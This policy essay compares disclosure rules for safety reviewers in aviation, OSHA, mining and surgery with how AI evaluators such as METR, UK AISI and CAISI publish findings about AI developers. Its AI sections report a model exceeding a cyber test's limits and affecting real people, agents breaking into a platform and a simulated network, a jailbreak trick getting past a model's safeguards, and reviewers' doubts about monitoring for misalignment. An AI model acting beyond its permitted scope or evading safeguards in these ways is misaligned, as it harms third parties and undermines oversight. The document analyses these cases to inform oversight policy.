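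Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). NASA soon received more than 5,000 a year, although the system's designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* later put the figure at 32,000 a year, and AOPA, the aircraft owners' and pilots' association, counted 94,302 in 2017. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month.

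Some of this growth has little to do with candor. Slides from NASA (2021) show that reports also reach the system through separate programs for airline staff and controllers, so the total depends partly on how many of those programs exist. Testing the candor argument would require knowing what share of problems a reviewer learns of, but nobody knows how many incidents went unreported in any of these years.

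### Confidentiality, immunity or a neutral recipient

NASA's system keeps reporters' names confidential, spares many of them punishment, and sends their reports to an agency that cannot discipline them. Changes in the rules over the years help to separate the effects of these three protections, though only roughly.

| Program | Who received reports | Protection from punishment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
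| Near-collision reports, 1968 to 1971 | FAA | Immunity, withdrawn after about a year | Reports fell sharply and the FAA abandoned the program |
| First safety reporting program, 1975 to 1976 | FAA | Limited immunity | Few reports |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 to 1979 | NASA | Waiver for everyone involved in a reported incident | About ten times as many reports |
| The same system since 1979 | NASA | Waiver of the penalty, for the reporter only | Long-term growth |

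The jump in 1976 is the best evidence for a neutral recipient. The FAA had already offered limited immunity, but most aviation organizations opposed its program because they distrusted the agency, which they believed had manipulated or withheld the data from the earlier near-collision study. But when NASA came in, the FAA also removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the data, and in return the organizations agreed to recommend the system to their members, so NASA's arrival may not explain all of the jump.

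The collapse of the near-collision program suggests that immunity matters too. Eisenbraun's account of it comes from congressional testimony by John Winant, the president of a business aviation association, who was arguing to keep immunity. Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall in reports.

The FAA tried to end immunity in 1979. Its administrator, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. On those figures, immunity blocked about one case in four. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. The chairman of the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA replied that the FAA had failed to check with NASA before its own deadline in about 28 percent of the blocked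 cases.

Under the compromise they reached, the FAA may now investigate and record a violation even if someone has reported the incident, but it waives the penalty for a reporter who meets certain conditions. The reporter must file within ten days and must not have violated the rules in the previous five years, and the violation must not have been deliberate. The FAA may not ask NASA to identify anyone in a report, and NASA may not give it that information.

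Eisenbraun wrote too soon after the change to measure its effect. The later growth in reports shows that a system can attract a great many without full immunity. But because the FAA has kept the partial waiver, we can't infer from this growth how many people would report if they could lose their license over any admission.

NASA hides who reported an aviation incident but publishes much of what they reported. The aviation evidence therefore gives good support for protecting the people who talk to a reviewer, but much less for also withholding the findings, as INPO does. Also, most of the reporters are individuals worried about their own careers, and a firm's managers may respond quite differently to the prospect of bad publicity.

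### Whether flying became safer

Some reports clearly led to safety changes. One night in the late 1970s, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot, worried about the terrain, asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. The report of this incident was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures there.

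NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts of this sort and credits the system with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule. It acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has changed in so many other ways since 1976 that a fall in crashes would prove little about the reporting system.

Bond doubted that the reports added much, saying that the FAA already knew of most of the problems they identified and that its regional directors unanimously agreed. NASA's advisory subcommittee judged the system valuable, but conceded in 1979 that it had not yet brought significant changes to aviation's organizations. Most of this debate took place in testimony and letters, and the participants had a stake in the outcome. The FAA wanted its enforcement powers back, and the pilots' and controllers' groups were defending a protection their members used.

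### Company programs and hospitals

Aviation companies also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, through which employees report problems. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records 1,072 reports from 292 participating members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the number involving regulatory violations fell from six to zero.

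The foundation suggests that members may have become safer, but also that fewer people may be taking part and that winter weather and holiday traffic raise the numbers early in the year. More candor raises the number of reports and better safety lowers it, so a reviewer can't tell from the count alone which has changed.

The FAA still uses the candor argument to justify new rules. In August 2025 it proposed protecting information from two national aviation safety programs because it expects confidentiality to encourage sharing, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2025). The summary cites no measurement of how much more companies would share.

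NASA notes that hospitals have built reporting systems on the aviation model. A 2005 federal law lets them send error reports to outside safety organizations and bars most uses of those reports in court. The reasoning is the same as in aviation, and the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. A hospital that files twice as many reports as its neighbor may have more errors or more honest staff. To tell which, a researcher would need an independent count of errors, perhaps from medical records, to compare with the reports from before and after the protection began. Without that comparison, a rise in reports is weak evidence that legal protection made staff more candid.

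### Press releases about workplace violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of American workplaces each year. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), the economist Matthew Johnson used that cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity.

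A firm with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so firms had little chance to stay just below it on purpose. Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers.

OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points, so Johnson adjusted his estimate. He found that a press release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces, a 73 percent drop from the 2.4 that inspectors would otherwise have found.

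Several checks support the result. It held when Johnson counted only inspections that OSHA had planned, which complaints and accidents do not trigger. He found no effect at false cutoffs, where no extra publicity occurred, and none on workplaces in other sectors. Inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers were also 47 percent less common near firms just above the real cutoff. That estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

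The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 version gave a minimum of 40, which left out any effect on workplaces more than 5 kilometers away. A drafter can rely on the direction of the result more than on either number.

Johnson also asked why employers responded. Violations that the press release had not described fell at least as much as those it had, which suggests that employers were not simply learning that OSHA was cracking down on certain violations. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations, while in the other counties Johnson found no improvement. He concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) notes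 that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect in the future.

Publication therefore seems to deter when the audience includes people who can punish the firm for a violation. Publishing selectively may also help. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so each press release described something unusual. A reviewer that announced every minor violation might get much less attention for each one.

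The study provides little evidence about candor, because Johnson did not measure whether managers or workers became less open with inspectors. OSHA can inspect a workplace and impose penalties without relying on the firm's goodwill, so a reviewer like INPO could lose more from publicity than OSHA did.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies with publicly traded securities to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what they must report, including violations, proposed penalties and deaths. They must also promptly file a notice when they receive certain serious orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspector.

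The inspector was already publishing these records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could study the effect of putting public information where more people would see it. Their paper, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners did and did not have to file the reports.

Citations fell by about 11 percent at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which suggests that improving safety made the mines slightly less productive. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the researchers measured citations per inspection hour, so the fall does not simply mean that inspectors spent less time there.

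Investors reacted more strongly to the more prominent notices. When an "imminent danger" order appeared in a company's filing as well as on the inspector's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website. The typical share price also fell by a further 1.4 percentage points. A database that few people read may therefore deter less than a short notice where investors already look.

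This design is weaker than Johnson's, because companies with traded securities may differ from other mine owners in ways that affect safety. Mine operators also report their own injuries, so publicity could have led some to report fewer. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar proportion, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Surgeons who changed their patients

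Publicity can also lead a firm to improve its record without improving its work. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more about the patient's condition than a database records. Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

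Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, and followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one, and a surgeon who avoids a sick patient can't remove that patient from the data.

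After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have the operation, but only if they had not been in hospital during the previous year. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, a common alternative.

Among sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. These patients also had more repeat heart attacks, and in one version of the analysis more of them died. Healthier patients gained a little, while hospital spending rose for both groups.

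Among people who had bypass surgery, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had concluded that publishing the figures improved care, but Dranove and his colleagues attribute the fall to the change in which patients had surgery. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said they had responded to the published figures by accepting only healthier candidates.

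The study covers at most the first four years after publication, and Dranove and colleagues caution that hospitals might improve in the longer run. One benefit they found was that more of the sicker heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. They suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, because that leaves doctors less room to choose their patients.

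The same problem can arise wherever a firm influences what a reviewer sees, as surgeons did by choosing their patients. A workplace inspector, by contrast, chooses which machines to check. Before publishing a score, a drafter should ask whether the firm could raise it by withholding difficult cases. If so, the reviewer should choose the cases itself or report on all of them.

### A break-even calculation

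Publicity may prevent some problems but lead people to hide others, so whoever drafts a disclosure rule needs a way to weigh one effect against the other. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the two effects interact.

Suppose an industry would have 100 problems if its reviewer kept all findings confidential. The reviewer learns of 80 percent of them and gets 70 percent of those fixed. That is 56 problems fixed, which leaves 44.

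A reviewer that publishes its findings learns of only 50 percent of problems, because people are less candid, but it gets 90 percent of those fixed. Out of 100 potential problems, 55 would remain if publicity prevented none from arising, 49.5 if it prevented 10 percent, and 44 if it prevented 20 percent, the same number as under the confidential rule.

For either rule, the formula is:

Problems remaining = 100 × (1 − share prevented) × (1 − share learned × share of those fixed)

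The break-even point is the share of problems that publicity must prevent for the public rule to do as well as the confidential one. The table shows how it moves when one input changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even if the input is 10 points lower | Break-even if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the confidential reviewer learns | 80% | 7% | 33% |
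| Share of those it gets fixed | 70% | 5% | 35% |
| Share the public reviewer learns | 50% | 31% | 4% |
| Share of those it gets fixed | 90% | 27% | 12% |

The confidential reviewer's fix rate matters most, by a narrow margin. Learning of a problem is of little use if the firm ignores private advice, as Peach Bottom's managers did for three years, yet people who argue about secrecy tend to focus on how much a reviewer learns. The public reviewer's fix rate matters least here, because it applies to fewer known problems. A rate of 90 percent may also be too high, since audit firms often fail to satisfy the PCAOB even when the penalty is publication.

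The studies suggest widely different values for the share prevented. With the 11 percent fall in mine citations, about 49 problems would remain under the public rule, and the confidential rule would do better. With Johnson's 73 percent, only 15 would remain. Neither figure fits the formula exactly, because the mine study measured the effect of making public records more prominent, and Johnson measured the effect on nearby workplaces in the same sector, not on a whole industry. There is no comparable estimate for the loss of candor, which I'd need to fill in the other half of the table.

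A reviewer may be able to avoid much of this trade-off by protecting the staff who talk to it while publishing the firm's violations. If it still learned of 70 percent of problems and got 90 percent of those fixed, only 37 of every 100 would remain, even if publicity prevented none. Aviation gives some reason to think this could work, since NASA publishes people's reports with their names removed.

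The formula counts every problem equally, which is a serious weakness if one of them could be catastrophic. If two rules each leave 44 problems unfixed, the one that fixes the catastrophic problem is better. Giving that problem more weight helps only if the drafter knows how likely each rule is to catch it. A worried engineer might report it under either rule, or a firm facing ruin might hide it under both.

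### From frequent, small harms to rare, large ones

Most of this evidence concerns frequent events. OSHA's inspectors found an average of two violations per inspection, so Johnson could detect a change within three years. An industry that expects one disaster in several decades could not test its disclosure rule this way.

The aviation evidence applies best where disasters follow frequent, smaller warnings with the same cause. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had encountered the same hazard that killed 92 people six weeks later. Confidential reports can reveal such a pattern even if crashes are rare. They help much less if the first visible sign of a problem is the disaster itself, or if staff do not recognize the warnings.

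Publicity's deterrent effect extends to large harms when a firm can prevent them by following rules it would otherwise break. Johnson's result on serious accidents modestly supports this. But publicity cannot deter a firm from creating a hazard that nobody knows about and that breaks no rule. It may even discourage firms from looking for such hazards, much as published death rates discouraged surgeons from taking the sickest patients.

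Firms respond to disasters, at least for a while. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent, and productivity fell by 11 percent. It estimated that the lost productivity cost about two and a half times what the safety gains were worth. The wide range in accident rates reflects how hard it is to measure the effects of rare events. The mines were responding to a disaster that had already happened, so the study provides little evidence on whether a published warning would have made them act beforehand.

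## What AI reviewers disclose now, by practice and by law

Nonprofits, contractors and government institutes review AI developers, mostly under agreements they negotiate with each developer. No industry body inspects these companies the way INPO inspects nuclear plants. The disclosure rule can therefore change from one report to the next, and outsiders may not know which rule applied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence what a reviewer examines and whether and when it publishes.

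### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The fullest public record concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It removes some passages from the public version and lets METR read a fuller one. For example, METR received five passages that the public did not when it reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026).

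METR has used this access to publicly criticize Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review next to an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which they can't do with a negotiated FINRA settlement.

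Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses Claude Mythos 5 and a second model identified only as "Model 2". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of one section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' own misbehavior had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

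Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But some of the evidence was only in Anthropic's internal risk report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review learned of this conclusion but not what the examples were. Without an outside reviewer, they would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

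A firm's veto can matter even if the firm never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid it. A review this critical shows little sign of softening, but outsiders cannot count the reviews that a veto has stopped.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The terms, as reported by Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, are more favorable to the reviewer than before:

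- Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
- Anthropic has no veto over publication.
- It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
- METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

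The last term requires the developer to give up very little confidentiality, and it lets readers see whether a gap in the report matters. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the reviewer's access better than its disclosure, since bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

### A conclusion without most of the evidence

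Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In it, METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. The October announcement had listed only narrow categories of information that Anthropic could redact, so a reader who had seen only the announcement would have underestimated Anthropic's control over this report. It is therefore useful for each report to state its own terms, as METR's do.

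METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This was a serious loss because another expert might have read the hidden evidence differently. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers lose less by having to trust the reviewer when a finding rests on a simple count.

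The public and private versions of the August risk report also differed on this subject. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold, while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

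The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. A disclosure rule that requires only accurate statements would allow this omission. It mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

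Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the full report and the reasons for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

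Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. White's letter does not address that point. A committee might leak the report, but Anthropic could limit access, for example by letting members read it without taking copies, as the NRC's inspectors did with INPO's evaluations. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but have few practical ways to enforce a demand against a company based abroad.

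### The case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she argues that researchers do not yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that developers' claims about that risk are often too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. An auditor's verdict is then largely a matter of judgment, so readers need the evidence to reach their own.

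Cotra also expects published evidence to help developers learn from one another. They mostly study each other's public reports, because sharing details in private is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who gain much less from faster development than company staff do, could also study the evidence and tell rigorous reviewers from friendly ones.

INPO gets lessons to its members without publishing them, but electric utilities rarely compete with each other as directly as AI developers do. Competition makes private sharing harder in AI. It also makes publication riskier for the company, because a detailed account of how it trains and monitors its models might help a rival's product team as well as its safety team. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for redacting METR's evidence.

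Cotra accepts that reviewers have limited time and must allow some redactions. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Her argument also concerns loss of control, where the evidence may not help an attacker much. It applies less well to a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the model's successful answers could be dangerous.

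### Who takes part

A developer that can't block a report may still be able to avoid appearing in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. But it also gave participants a "silent exit option", which let them leave the exercise without publicity.

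METR may have needed such an option to persuade rivals to join a voluntary exercise. But a company with a bad result has the most reason to leave, so the published results may look better than the industry as a whole. METR could reduce this problem by publishing how many companies left, although with so few developers, readers might guess which ones.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists in advance what METR would like to examine at any developer, including internal incidents, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up research. Readers can find gaps in the record by comparing this list with what METR has published about each company.

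### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models but has no legal power to make developers submit them. In May 2024 it published results for five models under color names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could not tell who had made them. It now names the models in much of what it publishes.

On August 4, 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report that AISI hosted. The public was therefore warned well before it got an explanation,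 which is reasonable for a hazard that other testers might also face.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to give AISI its latest model for testing. There is no evidence that the August publication was the reason. But a reviewer that depends on consent has to consider, each time it publishes something embarrassing, that the company may refuse access afterward, much as INPO worries that utilities would leave. Anthropic evidently kept working with AISI, since White's December letter described that work as continuing.

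In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. AISI also disclosed facts that weaken the result: the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the evidence supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' cyber capabilities.

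Here, a government published a finding about the dangerous capabilities of named models. Defenders and customers can use it to see what to prepare for, while the conclusion alone is of limited use to an attacker, who would still have to get past the safeguards. However, AISI and the developer agreed on the finding. Publishing that a developer had rated its own model's dangerous capabilities too low would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

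The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Two cases from September 2025 show how its disclosures can depend on whether it needs the developer's help. CAISI published a long evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the US models tested. DeepSeek had no contract that let it review or block the report.

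In the other case, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and then announced the findings itself. This protected users well and resembles how software researchers wait for a repair before publishing. But OpenAI chose when and how to tell the public. A reader comparing the two accounts might think the American product was safer, partly because CAISI had published less about it.

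A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI commercial information it otherwise keeps private can probably rely on the same public-records exemption that protected INPO's reports.

The US government has also acted against models without publishing a finding. Thomas describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, forcing the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Without published reasons, other developers can't tell what they should do differently, and the public can't judge whether a decision was justified.

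### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both separate what the public sees from what officials see. The California duties described below apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

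| Information | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework | Public, with redactions | EU's AI Office in full; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Risk assessment of a released model | Public summary | AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | State government, normally within 15 days | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
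| An outside evaluator's own report | No duty to send it to anyone | AI Office, if a report is available |

SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. If a developer hires one, its public summary must describe how far the evaluator was involved but need not include the evaluator's conclusions, so a reader could learn that METR had reviewed a model without learning that METR disagreed.

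The developer also decides what to redact from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the act sets up no routine check on whether redactions are justified.

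How a developer discloses a dangerous-capability finding under SB 53 depends largely on whether it has released the model. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by actual harm, so a test result showing that a model could help with an attack would not usually count as one. If the developer releases the model, the result should appear in its public summary. If it only uses the model internally, it instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

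From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymized incident totals. The anonymization may not hide much, because the act covers so few companies that a description of an unusual incident could identify the developer.

SB 53 has separate protections for people who speak up and for the firm's information. A large developer must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger internally, and it may not punish them for going to the authorities. This approach is closer to the aviation system than to INPO's blanket secrecy, although nobody has yet measured its effect on candor.

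New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports, but the act does not require annual audits.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Its SB 315 is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a duty to commission an audit doesn't necessarily include a duty to disclose it. What these audits do for the public will depend on who receives the auditor's report, who may redact it and whether public-records law applies to the state's copy.

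An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows how a statute can specify who sees an audit and what can be redacted. It would have required developers to publish a copy of each annual audit, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. Developers would also have had to give the attorney general the full version on request, and that copy would have been exempt from public-records requests. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and its replacement, SB 53, does not require audits.

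The EU code goes furthest in sharing an outside evaluator's findings beyond the company. Signatories must use independent evaluators for their riskiest models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The developer then gives the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality agreements, but does not have to endorse the reports or release them publicly. The code lets evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings.

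The code gives the public a weaker claim to information than California law does. Signatories have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make safeguards less effective, and EU officials must keep what they receive confidential. A developer might reasonably argue that it has little to publish because the AI Office can assess the risks without the public's help.

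### The White House accord

The six companies' pledge to hire outside auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The administration announced the deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors and form internal safety teams, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it knows which standards the auditor will check.

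Anthropic describes the pledge as one "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who reports only to the board. Anthropic chose to go further and agreed that METR will publish its assessments.

### What the 2026 proposals would publish

Google and Demis Hassabis want a FINRA-style body under federal supervision, and Hassabis told Axios he hoped it would be running before the end of 2026. Thomas, who favors the same model, points out that their proposals do not describe who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a finding. FINRA's publication rules apply at those stages, when it files a complaint, settles or issues a decision. We therefore cannot tell from the label "FINRA-style" whether the new body would publish its findings as FINRA does.

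Thomas fills in much of the missing procedure but does not mention publication. In his design, examiners audit developers throughout a model's life, and most disputes end in a settlement aimed at fixing the problem, so formal decisions would be rare. What outsiders learn would therefore depend mostly on whether settlements are public. He suggests stricter monitoring for repeat offenders, but without public records, only the body and its supervisor would know who they were.

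Some of his other ideas do affect disclosure. Safety officers from each company would form a committee with direct access to the body's board, an arrangement that could spread warnings about hazards without making them public. The government supervisor would keep a registry of approved open-weight models, the kind anyone can download. Businesses would need to see the registry to know which models they could use, so they would learn which ones had passed testing, though not necessarily why.

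ARI wants a government regulator to do the examining, at least at first. Its blueprint is specific about what developers must disclose:

- Each developer's safety framework goes into a public catalog.
- Test results for a publicly released model come out at the same time as the model, and risk reports follow regularly.
- Developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and within four business days of a major change. These filings are confidential, except for public summaries on safety, evaluation and human oversight.
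- The government publishes an annual report with aggregate information about automation.

ARI also proposes that no developer face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and that developers who correct their own errors in good faith be protected. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties. Developers would have one less reason to hide bad news, but they could still fear what an examiner might do with it, because findings could lead to tighter duties or show that a developer had broken its own framework.

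The blueprint does not say whether the government would publish what its examiners find about a particular developer. The government would use those findings in aggregate to improve the safety standards. In the blueprint's later phases, two examiners would check each developer in every area of risk, and a review would follow if their conclusions differed markedly. But unless the government published both conclusions, or at least said that they differed, outsiders would not know that the examiners disagreed.

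Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to the company's executives and board and, "in some cases", to regulators, while everyone else gets a summarized or redacted version. The public version would state the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them.

They also want each report to state one of four levels of assurance, showing how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word, because a published "pass" would mean something different at each level. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could the auditor rule out serious deception.

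Because developers change their models so often, Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A company could not then keep citing a favorable summary after changing the model it described. For this to help outsiders, the public summary would have to list those assumptions, and someone would have to announce when one had failed.

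## Writing a disclosure rule for dangerous-capability findings

AI reviewers mostly negotiate disclosure separately for each review. A standing rule would settle the terms before anyone knew whether the findings were embarrassing. The best starting point is probably a layered rule, under which the reviewer publishes the conclusion of a dangerous-capability finding but withholds any method that an attacker could copy. The few people who can check the evidence or act on it would receive the full finding.

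### Five types of finding

A reviewer can reach five types of conclusion about an AI developer.

| Type | Example | What could help an attacker | Can the developer fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into a company's network | The techniques that drew out the capability, and the model's successful answers | Uncertain, and not once people have downloaded the model |
| Weak safeguard | A reworded request gets past the model's refusals | The wording | Usually, if the developer runs the model itself |
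| Security flaw | An outsider could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it up | The location of the flaw, until the developer repairs it | Usually |
| Breach of the developer's own safety framework | The developer skipped a test it had promised to run | Usually nothing | It can run the test late |
| False public statement | The developer reports that a model stayed below a limit it had crossed | Usually nothing | It can publish a correction |

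A disclosure rule written for faults can miss a finding about a dangerous capability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behavior that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A model that is good at breaking into networks may not fit that definition if its developer built it for security testers. The paper's proposed reporting system also accepts reports of hazards, and a disclosure rule should cover them too.

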